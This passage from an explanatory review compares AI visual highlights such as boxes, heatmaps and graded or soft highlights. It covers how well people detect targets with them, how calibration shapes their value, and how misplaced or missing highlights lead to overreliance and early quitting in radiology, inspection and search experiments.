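| Wagner and Schlippe | 33 physicians and students | Rate explanations and diagnose X-rays | Box, heatmap and others | Method behind the highlight, and probably the cases | Boxes rated higher; most false diagnoses with heatmaps |
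| Padmanabhan and colleagues | 52 people with varied jobs | Choose the best summary | Ellipses, contours, dots, polygons | Amount of detail kept | 57% of votes for polygons |
| Baldassarre and colleagues | 34 people | Rate help in spotting deepfakes | Heatmap, ellipse, spots, facial features | Extra model to locate facial features | Structured drawings rated higher |
| Tang and colleagues | 10 radiologists | Find nodules on chest X-rays | Text, score, overlay | Each version added information | Only text helped significantly; 8 of 10 preferred the overlay |
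| Josephs and colleagues | 298 online participants | Judge whether videos are fake | Text, distorted video | Distortion also exposed the flaws | More accurate with distortion |

The results seem to conflict mostly because the studies tested very different heatmaps. Boxes got the highest ratings in Wagner and Schlippe's survey, where the heatmap was a classifier's saliency map that physicians had to interpret to understand a diagnosis. Heatmaps did better than outlines in the Seoul study, where the heatmap was a coloured patch over a suspected abnormality. A trainee could use that patch without knowing what the colours meant, because it showed where to look.

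In the Seoul experiment, ratings and performance agreed fairly well. The trainees gave the outline and the heatmap overall ratings of 4 out of 5 and the combined display a 5, and the combined display also had the highest detection rate. Three of the five trainees preferred the combined display, one the outline and one the heatmap. However, Hong and colleagues caution that individual preferences didn't match individual accuracy perfectly.

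Ratings are nonetheless likely to reflect how clear and comfortable a display is much more reliably than how many targets people find with it. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour doesn't know about the miss, so it can't lower their rating, but clutter, confusing colours and extra reading are obvious straight away. In de Witte and colleagues' aquarium experiment, people trusted correct boxes slightly more than correct dots, although they counted less accurately with the boxes.

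A rating also depends on what people think they are judging. Someone asked whether a heatmap is understandable may consider whether it explains the diagnosis, and a red patch on a lung doesn't explain much. For detection, the patch may only need to be hard to overlook.

Comfort still matters, because people may ignore or switch off a display they dislike. In Seoul, the combined display scored 3 out of 5 for visual fatigue, compared with 2 for each of the others, and one trainee rated it 5. Hong and colleagues point out that radiologists in practice have to read many images in a limited time, so a line, a colour and a number on every finding could become tiring. Their experiment doesn't show whether readers would keep making the extra finds after months of daily use.

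## Whether the difference lies in the shape or in the information

If people find more tumours with heatmaps than with plain boxes, this could be because a heatmap also shows how strong the evidence is at each point. A designer could then get the same benefit from a box by using line thickness, colour or a number to show the strength of the evidence. A patch of flat colour over everything above a threshold looks like a heatmap but, like a plain box, shows only which areas are flagged.

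### What a threshold removes

Suppose a system examines 1,000 locations in a set of scans, and 100 of those locations contain a tumour. It gives each location a strong, middling or weak score. Of the locations with a tumour, 60% get a strong score, 30% a middling score and 10% a weak score. Of the healthy locations, 5% get a strong score, 15% a middling score and 80% a weak score.

| Score | Tumours | Healthy locations | Chance of a tumour |
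|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Middling | 30 | 135 | 18% |
| Weak | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| Strong or middling | 90 | 180 | 33% |

With three clearly different colours, a radiologist who knows the system's record can tell the top three rows apart. If the system instead draws the same box around every strong or middling location, each box implies a 33% chance. That is much too low for 105 of the boxed locations and much too high for the other 165. The weak locations can still be identified because they have no box.

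The lost information matters only if it would change what someone does. Suppose a follow-up scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds a certain level, and the radiologist relies on the highlight alone.

| Follow-up worthwhile above | Followed up with plain boxes | Followed up with graded highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 locations, 90 tumours | 270 locations, 90 tumours |
| 25% | 270 locations, 90 tumours | 105 locations, 60 tumours |
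| 40% | None | 105 locations, 60 tumours |
| 70% | None | None |

The two displays lead to different decisions only if the level is between 18% and 57%. At 25%, the graded highlights lead to 30 fewer tumours found but also 135 fewer needless scans. A level of 25% means that finding one tumour is worth three needless scans, so finding 30 more tumours would justify only 90. The graded highlights are therefore better at this level, but an experiment that measured only the hit rate would favour the other display.

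A designer could get the same result at a threshold of 25% or 40% by boxing only the strong locations. This works if everyone who uses the system wants the same threshold. But a hospital that follows up anything above 10% would miss the 30 middling tumours, because their locations would look the same as the weak ones. With graded highlights, viewers can choose their own threshold.

They are also useful because radiologists look at the scan as well as the highlight. The two sources combine most simply as odds:

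$$\text{odds after looking} = \text{odds from the highlight} \times \frac{P(\text{impression} \mid \text{tumour})}{P(\text{impression} \mid \text{healthy})}$$

The odds of a tumour are 1.33 (60 to 45) for a strong score, 0.22 for a middling one and 0.5 for a plain box. Suppose the radiologist's own impression of a location is three times as common with tumours as with healthy tissue. The chance of a tumour is then 80% with a strong score, 40% with a middling one and 60% with a plain box. A radiologist who reports anything above 50% would report every such location when shown plain boxes, but only those with strong scores when shown graded highlights.

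At this 50% level, gradation changes some decisions when the ratio in the formula is between 0.75 and 4.5, which means the location looks neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased. The calculation assumes that the radiologist's impression is independent of the system's score once we know whether there is a tumour. In practice both depend on the same image, so they will often be wrong together, which will make the gain smaller.

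People can also use gradation to decide where to look first. Someone with time to check only 105 locations would reach 60 tumours by starting with the strong scores, but about 35 by picking plain boxes at random.

### Six patches of coloured dots

Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2016) tested whether people can use this extra information. They showed non-experts six patches of coloured dots, at most one of which was a target. Dots in a target tended towards red and those in the other patches towards blue-green, but the colours overlapped (d′ = 2.5). People clicked on the patch that looked most like a target and rated from 1 to 6 how likely it was to be one.

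A simulated CAD system provided a second source of evidence, independent of the visible colours and also with a d′ of 2.5. In the binary version, a grey ring appeared around every patch whose CAD signal passed a threshold. These rings marked 90% of targets and 10% of the other patches. In the graded version, every patch had a ring, which was a stronger turquoise the more likely the patch was to be a target.

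Fifteen people took part in the first experiment, with 150 trials per condition and a target in half of them. The area under the ROC curve was larger with graded rings than with binary ones (p = 0.017), and people did not take significantly longer. Graded rings combined with coloured dots also outperformed either alone, so people were using both sources.

Even a perfect observer would gain little from a graded ring over a binary one in this task. For a single patch that is equally likely to be a target or not, an observer who ideally combined the visible colour with a graded ring would have a d′ of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.54, and would be right 96% of the time. An observer with a binary ring would do best by requiring less redness to call a patch a target if it had a ring than if it didn't, and would be right about 95% of the time. We should therefore expect a small benefit, and Cunningham and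 colleagues describe the one they found as modest.

In the second experiment, 12 people looked for targets that appeared in either 50% or 10% of trials. One binary version used a stricter threshold, which marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches, and the other used a looser threshold, which marked 95% and 20%. The graded rings were significantly better than the looser version, but not significantly better than the stricter one (p = 0.10). People missed more targets in every condition when targets were rare, but rarity did not significantly change the advantage of the graded rings.

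The third experiment does most to separate information from shape. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the rings with an asterisk beside each patch, and 15 people used four versions:

- every asterisk white, which conveyed nothing;
- blue asterisks beside patches above the threshold, and white ones beside the rest;
- every asterisk somewhere between black and blue, depending on the CAD signal;
- the same gradation, but only for patches above the threshold, with the rest white.

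The last version had the same marks in the same places as the binary one. The only difference was that their colour varied with the evidence, and people did better with it (p = 0.036). Grading every patch raised the area by only about 1% more, which was not significant. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from distinguishing strong marks from weaker ones, which a designer could do without colouring the whole image.

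These experiments are good evidence that gradation can help by itself, but the conditions were favourable. The CAD signal contained evidence that people couldn't see, whereas a real system analyses the same image as the radiologist. People also had six separate objects to judge, so they couldn't overlook one, and the marks sat beside or around the dots without covering them.

### Fading out the unlikely places

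Kneusel and Mozer tested gradation in tasks that required much more searching. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, they argue that experts tend to reject boxes partly because a box doesn't show how far to trust it. Their alternative, soft highlighting, makes each part of the image more or less conspicuous depending on the classifier's confidence that it contains a target. In a satellite photograph, for example, likely locations have more saturated colours.

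In the first of seven experiments, 25 people had 15 seconds to click on all ten 2s in a grid of 100 handwritten digits. A simulated classifier gave each digit a confidence score between 0 and 1, which set the digit's shade. Digits with high scores were nearly black, and those with the lowest scores almost disappeared into the pale background. The classifier's d′ ranged from 0, where the shading was random, to 9.24, where it was practically perfect. In a control condition, every digit was the same grey.

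Better classifiers led to faster searches throughout the 15 seconds, and even a classifier with a d′ of 0.75 seemed to help. With its shading, people took 10.7 seconds on average to find eight targets, compared with 11.4 without shading and 11.5 with random shading. But times for finding five targets did not differ reliably, and Kneusel and Mozer admit that they checked several measures for a difference. The evidence that this weak classifier helps is much less secure than the evidence for better ones.

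People probably weren't reading the shades as probabilities, because the same shade meant very different things in different trials. For a digit with confidence $x$, the odds of a target in this simulation are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{\theta-1}$$

where 1/9 reflects the ten targets among 100 digits and θ sets the quality of the classifier. A confidence of 0.9 implied a 25% chance of a target with the weak classifier (θ = 1.5) and 99% with a good one (θ = 4). The researchers mixed these conditions at random, although people could partly judge the classifier's quality from how evenly the shades were spread. To search efficiently, they only needed to start with the darkest digits.

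In later experiments, Kneusel and Mozer compared soft highlights with hard ones such as boxes. They used digits and natural images, and a real neural network supplied the confidence for the natural images. They report that people and classifier together performed better with soft highlights than with hard ones.

That result favours soft highlighting as a whole, but it doesn't show that the extra information caused the benefit. Soft highlights also have no border and make the unlikely areas harder to see. Removing competing detail can help even when the removal conveys nothing about the target, as Krupinski and colleagues found with greyed-out X-rays. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to test a soft highlight with only two levels, or a box whose line varied with the AI's confidence.

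### Larger marks for stronger evidence

Mammography software once used the size of a mark to show the estimated likelihood of cancer, not the size of the tumour. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied one such system in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. It placed an asterisk on a suspected mass and a triangle on suspected calcifications (small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer), and made the marks larger when the algorithm's score was higher.

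Eight readers at two British screening centres took part, and the analysis covered 315 women with cancer, some diagnosed years later, and 861 without. The table gives the share of women the readers would have called back for further tests. For women with cancer, a recall counts only if the mark was on the cancer itself.

| Largest mark | Women with cancer called back | Women without cancer called back |
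|---|---|---|
| Small, mass | 71% (17 of 24) | 5% (14 of 275) |
| Large, mass | 94% (49 of 52) | 10% (19 of 197) |
| Small, calcifications | 79% (11 of 14) | 3% (2 of 72) |
| Large, calcifications | 68% (13 of 19) | 45% (5 of 11) |

For masses, readers made more correct call-backs and more unnecessary ones when the marks were larger. For calcifications, only the unnecessary call-backs increased significantly. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that readers may call back any woman with suspicious calcifications, whatever the size of the mark, because they think she needs a biopsy.

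The size of a mass mark did contain useful information. Based on the counts in the table, the odds that a mark was on a cancer were about three times as high for a large mark as for a small one. But cancer is so rare in screening that even a large mark was usually not on a cancer. If the figures for women without cancer are scaled up to the roughly 10,000 women in the full study, about 2% of large mass marks and under 1% of small ones were on a cancer.

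It is much less clear that the size of the marks influenced the readers. They examined each mammogram and noted any abnormalities before they saw the marks. A mass that looks obvious to a person will often get a high score from the algorithm too, so large marks would coincide with more call-backs even if the readers ignored them. Gilbert and colleagues recognise this problem. They found no significant correlation between mark size and tumour size, but a small tumour can still look very suspicious. They say a proper test would have readers judge the same mammograms with marks of a single size.

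Gilbert and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Taylor and colleagues, in which the software circled the marks more likely to indicate cancer, and readers were more likely to respond to those marks. These circles indicated a higher probability of cancer, whereas the circles in the 1993 chest X-ray experiments conveyed nothing about the tumour, so the two kinds of circle may have helped readers for different reasons.

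### The same boxes with more information

Two experiments from 2026 kept the boxes and varied what people learned about the system's confidence. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) simulated baggage checks in which a red rectangle marked any item the system detected. A message below the image had either two levels ("Danger" and "Safe") or four, adding "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Different groups used a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item.

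At 70% and 80%, performance did not differ significantly between the messages. At 90%, people did worse with the four-level message than with the binary one (p = 0.003). Their average d′ was 1.87 with the four-level message and about 2.84 with the binary message, compared with 2.56 for the system alone.

With the 90% system, the graded message could reduce errors only slightly. At the frequencies Zhou chose, someone who followed the binary message would make 10 errors in 100 bags, and someone who reported an item only after "Danger", not "Warning", would make 9. With the 70% system, the same strategy would reduce errors from 30 to 25. Gradation therefore helps most when the system is unreliable, which is also when people told Zhou they wanted more information.

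This explains why four levels didn't help much, but not why they did harm. The extra levels may have made people doubt a system they would have done better to follow. However, each group had only six people, so one or two who misunderstood the messages could have produced much of the difference. The null results at 70% and 80% are no more reliable, although people also performed similarly with graded and binary advice in another experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*.

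The other experiment was larger and had a better result. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 online workers to correct a detector's boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street photographs. Half saw ordinary boxes. The other half saw the same boxes with borders coloured from blue to red, where red meant the detector was unsure of the box's position.

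The detector's boxes had an average IoU of 86.9% with the correct ones. People raised this to 88.3% with ordinary boxes and 89.0% with coloured ones, so the colours increased the improvement by about half. People were also faster with coloured boxes, taking 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7, although this difference was significant only in a one-sided test. The colours had no significant benefit on the easiest third of the images.

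The researchers also recorded which boxes people changed. With ordinary boxes, people were less likely to edit the uncertain ones, which most needed correction. With coloured borders, they edited uncertain boxes more often and certain ones less often. The colours changed where people put their effort, although the instructions probably contributed, since only the group with coloured borders was told to pay particular attention to red.

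Both the task and the information differed somewhat from those that matter for detection. People didn't have to find the objects, and the colours showed doubt about where an object's edges were, not about whether it was there. Red also meant nearly the opposite of what it meant in the Seoul heatmaps, where it stood for high confidence. Someone who moved between the two displays without reading the instructions could easily focus on the wrong boxes.

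### When the strength of a highlight misleads

Graded highlights can worsen detection if people ignore the faint ones. In the example with 1,000 locations, suppose a radiologist recognises every tumour where she checks carefully and half of the tumours elsewhere. With plain boxes, she checks all 270 boxed locations and finds 95 tumours. With graded highlights, she finds 80 if she checks only the strong ones. The faint highlights correctly indicated an 18% chance of a tumour, but she would have found more tumours with plain boxes, which don't distinguish strong from faint.

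There is some evidence that showing a detector's confidence leads people to neglect some of the objects it marks. In Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' experiment, people less often edited the blue boxes, which marked confident detections, and the researchers warn that they might skip such boxes altogether. Skipping them is sensible when the detector's confidence is justified and harmful when it isn't. Kneusel and Mozer, however, found no sign that shading slowed people down later in a search, when the remaining targets were mostly the pale ones. But their participants had a reason to keep looking, because they knew there were always ten targets, whereas a radiologist doesn't know how many tumours a scan contains.

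Another problem is calibration. A system is well calibrated if, among all the locations to which it gives a 57% chance, about 57% contain a target. This can fail as soon as the system moves to a new setting. If only 1% of locations contain a tumour instead of 10%, and the scores are otherwise as informative as before, the probabilities in the example become:

| Highlight | Tumours in 10% of locations | Tumours in 1% of locations |
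|---|---|---|
| Strong | 57% | 11% |
| Middling | 18% | 2% |
| Weak | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Plain box (strong or middling) | 33% | 4% |

A legend that explained dark red as "57%" would now overstate the risk about fivefold. A plain box would also be less reliable than before, but it wouldn't show a false number. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the colours would still help someone decide where to look first. Poor calibration is therefore more dangerous when people use the highlight to decide whether to report a tumour than when they use it to guide their search. If strong scores are no more likely to be right than middling ones, the order is misleading too.

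The values in a saliency map have a more basic problem, because they measure relevance to the model's answer and not the probability of a target. A heatmap drawn from them looks graded, but what it grades isn't the quantity in the worked example. Dividing by the highest value, as software usually does, is only part of the reason. Even on a fixed scale, relevance and probability can differ in at least three ways:

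- Size: if a tumour contributes 12 points to the classifier's score, spread evenly over 4 cells of the map, each cell has a value of 3. If a larger tumour contributes the same amount over 24 cells, each has a value of 0.5. The larger tumour would look much fainter, although the classifier might be just as sure of it.
- Context: a classifier may learn that patients with a chest drain often have a collapsed lung. The drain would then be highly relevant to the diagnosis, but it isn't the disease.
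- Redundancy: if one tumour is enough for a confident answer, a second may add very little to it and stay blue.

To turn relevance into probability, developers would have to take many images with known targets, group the locations by relevance and count how many in each group contain a target. They could then use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as relevance rises, and colour the map by the resulting probability. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used this method to calibrate their detector's uncertainty about the edges of boxes. With a saliency map, the curve might be almost flat, and the colours would then be of little use for locating targets.

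The experiments with graded highlights don't necessarily support the usual kind of heatmap. Cunningham and colleagues graded their marks by a signal that separated targets from other patches, and Kneusel and Mozer used a classifier's confidence at each location. A Grad-CAM map looks like these displays but doesn't contain the same kind of information.

### Comparisons that hold the information constant

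The table sorts the main comparisons by whether the form of the highlight or its information changed.

| Comparison | Form | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Krupinski and colleagues: circle or no circle at a known location | Different | Same (none) |
| Hong and colleagues: outline and number, with or without colour | Different | Same |
| *Graphical Perception*: contours or heatmaps | Different | Nearly the same |
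| Cunningham and colleagues: binary or graded asterisks above a threshold | Same | Different |
| Zhou: message with two or four levels | Same | Different |
| Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues: boxes with plain or coloured borders | Nearly the same | Different |
| Kneusel and Mozer: soft highlights or boxes | Different | Different |

Only the first three rows can show an effect of form alone. The first two do show one, because the circle and the added colour each improved detection.

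A highlight can help even when it doesn't show which place holds the target. *Errors in Visual Search*, by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, uses eye tracking to follow up earlier experiments in which marking the position of every item in a noisy display reduced errors. Such marks can't single out the target, so they must either lead people to look at places they would have skipped or help them examine each place better.

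Form and information aren't always separate, though. In the Seoul experiment, the colour only repeated the score printed beside the outline, but the trainees could take in a red patch at a glance, whereas they had to read the number. The form may therefore have affected how much of the information they used.

To measure the effects of form and information in one task, researchers would need four displays that mark the same places: a box with a fixed line, a box whose line thickens with the probability of a target, a patch of fixed colour, and a patch whose colour strengthens with that probability. If the graded box worked as well as the graded patch, and the fixed box as well as the fixed patch, the advantage of heatmaps would come from their information. If each patch worked better than the matching box, the advantage would come at least partly from their form.

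## What happens when the highlight is wrong or missing

Accurate highlights save people from having to search an image, so people may not search when a highlight is wrong. Müller and colleagues infer from earlier research that the most effective highlights also carry the highest risk of overreliance. If that is true of visual form, a designer who compares boxes with heatmaps only on images where both are right will tend to pick the one with the higher risk of overreliance.

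### Boxes on the wrong chocolate bar

Two chocolate-inspection experiments from 2023 give some of the clearest figures on this risk. Each had 30 participants, who inspected moulds of 81 bars. In one block they saw only the AI's verdict, and in another they also saw red boxes. The verdict appeared for 1.5 seconds, then the mould, and participants had five seconds to answer. They did not know that the system was right in only 70% of trials.

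In the first experiment, correct boxes cut errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, while misplaced boxes raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%. But some faults were much harder to detect than others. Participants made errors on 4% of the moulds with air bubbles and 45% of those with fractures. The second experiment used only fractures, with uniform lighting and 150 trials per block instead of 90.

| Outcome (experiment 2) | Errors, verdict only | Errors, verdict and boxes | Seconds, verdict only | Seconds, verdict and boxes |
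|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Misplaced box | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Miss | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Correct rejection | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| False alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Only the first two differences in errors were significant. The block without boxes could not include misplaced ones, so its figure in the second row is for matching moulds that the AI had correctly classified as faulty.

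Overall, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct detections were much more common than misplaced boxes. In the first experiment, people did about as well without any AI as with the verdict alone, so the benefit came from the boxes.

Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that misplaced boxes cut the time participants spent searching the rest of the mould from 2.6 seconds to 1.6, and the share of trials in which they looked at the fault from 74.9% to 53.6%. Errors rose by 25 percentage points as this share fell by 21, so most of the extra errors probably involved faults that people never looked at. In the early radiology work, by contrast, radiologists had looked directly at most of the tumours they missed.

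Both the benefit and the harm were more than twice as large in the second experiment as in the first. This fits the idea that benefit and harm grow together, at least as a task gets harder. But the boxes looked the same in both experiments, so the comparison can't show that a more helpful visual form is also a more harmful one.

### Why people stopped at an empty box

When the box was misplaced, the AI's verdict of "faulty" was still correct, so someone who trusted it blindly would have done very well. Participants seem instead to have checked the box, found nothing wrong and concluded that the whole mould was fine, so Müller and colleagues see little sign of overreliance. But people did search less because of a wrong box, and that is also a form of reliance.

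Participants also apparently treated an empty box as stronger evidence that a mould was intact than it was. Each block in the second experiment had 15 false alarms and 15 misplaced boxes, so after someone had found nothing in a box, there was still a 50% chance of a fault elsewhere. Without a box, the chance was 30% (15 misses against 35 correct rejections). People should therefore have searched longer after an empty box than with no box, but on intact moulds they answered sooner (3.1 seconds against 3.5).

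Stopping early would make more sense in a factory where faults are rare. If only 1% of moulds were faulty and the system made each kind of error at the same rate as before, there would be about a 0.5% chance of a fault elsewhere after an empty box. Müller and colleagues question whether it is worth a lot of effort to find the one bar in several hundred that an AI may have missed.

They also compare the task with recognising a dog. If a highlight fell on the grass beside a dog, nobody would conclude that the picture had no dog in it, because the dog is easy to see. Checking 81 bars for a tiny fracture takes much more work, so people may judge the AI's verdict only by the evidence in the box.

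Müller and colleagues point out that people did about as badly when the system missed the fault and showed no box (50.9% errors) as when it misplaced the box (54.1%). The rise from 29.3% to 54.1% is so large because it compares a misplaced box with a correct verdict and no box. Without boxes, people made errors on 29.3% of these faulty moulds when the verdict was right, and on 43.1% of faulty moulds when it was wrong. A misplaced box wiped out that advantage, so it was clearly worse than a correct verdict with no box, but not clearly worse than a complete miss.

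### Why false alarms did no harm here

False alarms in the chocolate task saved people a second and didn't increase their errors. Every irregularity in the chocolate counted as a fault, so people could see at a glance that the box contained none. They could then stop searching and correctly answer "okay". The same shortcut led to the wrong answer when the fault was outside the box.

False alarms are more dangerous when the highlight marks something that resembles a target. In the eye-tracking study by Matsumoto and colleagues, published in January 2026, 12 of the healthy X-rays had a box around something that readers often mistake for a tumour, such as overlapping ribs or the shadow of a nipple. The three radiologists' accuracy rates imply that they judged these X-rays correctly 23 times out of 36 with the boxes and 31 times without. One radiologist accepted eight of the 12 false boxes, and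 the other two accepted one each.

Expertise can make a false highlight easier to reject. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2022) asked people to find cooling towers of a particular curved shape in photographs. The system marked towers with boxes that were right 80% of the time. Wrong outputs made online workers less accurate than they were without aid, but did not reduce the accuracy of a small group of nuclear experts. The researchers suggest that novices weren't sure whether the tower in the box had the right shape, so they deferred to the system.

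### How many misplaced boxes are too many

The second chocolate experiment allows a rough estimate of how often boxes can be misplaced before they do more harm than good. A correct box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. If $m$ is the share of boxes on faulty moulds that are misplaced, the two effects cancel out when

$$30.8\,(1-m) = 24.8\,m, \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{30.8}{55.6} \approx 0.55$$

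Boxes on faulty moulds would stop reducing errors once about 55% of the boxes were in the wrong place. In the experiment, 18% (15 of 85) were. The effects in the first experiment give a break-even point of 58%.

This calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same as the system gets worse, which is unrealistic. People who keep finding empty boxes will probably stop trusting the boxes and search the rest of the image, so misplaced boxes will do less harm, but they may also take longer to accept correct ones.

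Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested how people adapt to highlights of differing accuracy. The 163 participants in the analysis looked for a T among similar L-shaped letters, on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no highlights. The other two saw red circles, which enclosed the T in either 75% or 25% of the displays that had one, and another letter in the rest. Participants did not know in advance how accurate the circles were.

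| Targets found | No circles | 75% of circles on the target | 25% of circles on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle on the target | n/a | 89% | 84% |
| Circle on another letter | n/a | 42% | 62% |
| All displays with a target | 63% | 78% | 67% |

In the group with the more accurate circles, a correct circle raised the hit rate by 26 percentage points compared with no circles, and a misplaced one lowered it by 21. These effects happen to give the same break-even point, with 55% of circles misplaced. If the effects had been the same in the group with the less accurate circles, 75% of which were misplaced, that group would have found only 54% of targets. It actually found 67%, slightly more than people without circles, but not significantly so.

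The group with poor circles adapted well. They found more targets when a circle was correct, so they were still using the circles, but a misplaced circle barely affected them. They also had good reason to keep searching when a circle enclosed the wrong letter, because the chance of a target elsewhere was 43%, compared with 20% in the group with better circles. People's own estimates were close, at 37% and 23%.

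Adaptation has limits. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and Watson (2023) in which people still relied somewhat on the marks after being told to ignore them completely. People also can adapt only to errors they notice. If a hospital's new scanner suddenly made an AI system much less accurate, radiologists might rely on it as before for some time, and during that time the fixed-effect calculation would be closer to the truth.

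In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), online workers again looked for a T, with simulated AI boxes that were right in 50% to 95% of images, depending on the system. Workers were more accurate overall with more accurate systems, but less likely to notice the systems' errors. They were significantly worse at rejecting false alarms with the 95% system than with the 50% system, even though they only had to check the letter inside the box.

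People's beliefs about the system's accuracy also seem to matter. Among people who used the 50% system, those who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67% of the images where it made an error, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. Overestimating the system may cause people to miss its errors, but people who miss its errors will also think it is better than it is. Each person who used the most accurate system saw only two errors of each kind, so the results for rare errors are less certain.

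### Early quitting and unmarked targets

Moher and colleagues use the term "early quitting" for ending a search sooner than one otherwise would. It is easiest to see in displays without a target, because people have to decide for themselves when they have searched enough. In these displays, people without circles took 4.4 seconds to answer. People in the group with accurate circles took 3.3 seconds when a circle enclosed one of the letters and 3.5 seconds when there was no circle.

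Most of this speed-up happened even without a circle on the screen. People seem to have adopted a quicker way of searching throughout, and a circle on the wrong letter shortened the search only slightly more. Another possible explanation is that displays without a circle never had a target in either group with circles, so anyone who noticed this could have safely answered at once. But people in the group with accurate circles guessed that 18% of those displays had a target, so most of them had probably not noticed.

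An earlier experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) also used red circles to mark some targets and some other items. According to Moher and colleagues, people were again more likely to miss a target when the circle was on something else, and they looked at less of the display when there were circles. However, they did not answer measurably faster, and some displays had several circles, which makes it harder to attribute the misses to early quitting.

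A missing highlight can do similar harm. People in Matzen and colleagues' experiments found 74% of targets without any aid. When the AI system missed the target or boxed the wrong letter, they were right less than 70% of the time, whatever the system's overall accuracy. They were apparently reassured when they saw no box.

In another of these experiments, people did significantly worse with misses than with misplaced boxes, which seems to conflict with the chocolate results. But in each set of images compared, the system made only one kind of error. In the sets where the only errors were misplaced boxes, every image with a box contained a target somewhere, so people could answer "target present" whenever they saw a box, without finding the T. The result therefore doesn't show that misplaced boxes interfere less with searching.

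Absent boxes had a less consistent effect on the chocolate inspectors. They judged intact moulds slightly faster when the system could show boxes, even though none appeared. But when the system missed a fault, their errors did not rise significantly, and they looked at the fault about as often as before (68% of trials in both cases). Müller and colleagues suggest that people had often found the fault before the missing box could reassure them enough to stop searching.

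In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, the fastest radiologist did badly not only on the 12 lesions without any box but also on another 12 where the box was in the wrong place. For the two kinds together, the paper's totals imply the following numbers of finds:

| Radiologist | Experience | Unmarked lesions found with the AI on | Found with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
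| 2 | 5 years | 2 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| 3 | 1 year | 13 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

With the AI, the second radiologist found 16 more of the correctly boxed lesions but 14 fewer of the unmarked ones, so their overall hit rate rose only slightly, from 79.2% to 80.8%.

The second radiologist took a median of about 5 seconds per correctly boxed image, compared with 13 to 15 for the others. The boxes may not explain this speed, although it is what we would expect from someone who checks the box and moves on. The same radiologist was even faster without boxes, with a median of 4.4 seconds, though practice could have helped in that later session. The finding that people searched more widely with boxes came only from images with a correct box, so it is not evidence that they do so when a box is wrong.

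People can also stop searching too early when an image contains several targets. Müller and colleagues mention a follow-up experiment in which moulds could contain several faults and the AI sometimes highlighted only some of them. A small subset of participants stopped looking for other faults once they saw one highlighted. This could affect the choice of format, because a single box can leave out regions that a heatmap would show.

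### Whether the format changes the harm

None of these experiments compares a wrong box with a wrong heatmap. Müller and colleagues used only boxes, which were orderly, uniform and perfectly centred on the fault. They name this as a limitation because a highlight's appearance can change its effects.

The older experiments with circles and headset cues offer little evidence of a link between form and harm. In the 2024 review, Müller describes work by Maehigashi and colleagues in which well-placed, easily interpreted saliency maps could lead people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. This suggests that a better-looking explanation can be more dangerous, but the maps differed in where they highlighted the image as well as in how easy they were to interpret.

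The closest thing to a direct test is a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) asked people to look for a T with no aid or with one of five displays: a box, heatmap or mask on the image itself, or a histogram or a sentence such as "The target is in the top left quadrant" beside it. They combined each display with correct outputs, misses, false alarms and misplaced highlights, which is necessary to test whether the most helpful format is also the most harmful.

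Displays on the image generally helped more than those beside it. In *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*, Gastelum and colleagues report that people found 74% of targets unaided, over 90% with a correct output and about 68% with a misplaced one. These figures are averages across the formats, so they don't show whether misplaced boxes did more harm than misplaced heatmaps. Matzen and colleagues write that in their earlier study with a similar task, people performed better with boxes than with other displays. Boxes could still have done more harm than other displays on the images where they were wrong, despite the better average.

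The table compares results from experiments with misplaced highlights. The last column gives the share of hits that people lost because of a misplaced highlight.

| Experiment | Hit rate, no highlight | Correct highlight | Misplaced highlight | Hits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, mixed faults | 81–83% | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| Müller and colleagues, fractures | 67–71% | 98% | 46% | 35% |
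| Moher and colleagues, accurate circles | 63% | 89% | 42% | 33% |
| Moher and colleagues, inaccurate circles | 63% | 84% | 62% | 2% |
| Gastelum and colleagues, all formats | 74% | Over 90% | 68% | 8% |

To interpret the last column, suppose that people who find nothing in a highlight either give up or search the rest of the image as well as they would have without it. If they give up in a share $s$ of cases and their usual hit rate is $h$, their hit rate with a misplaced highlight is $(1-s)h$, so the share of hits lost is $s$. With the fractures, for example, people behaved as if they gave up in 35% of cases. In the eye-tracking data, however, most people shortened their search by varying amounts instead of abandoning it.

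In this model, the benefit of a correct highlight depends on how well people recognise a target inside it, while the harm of a misplaced one depends on how often they give up afterwards. A format could therefore improve recognition without making people give up more often. In Moher and colleagues' experiment, two groups saw the same red circles and benefited almost equally from the correct ones, but only one group lost much from the misplaced ones. The most helpful highlights therefore need not do the most harm, though they may often do so.

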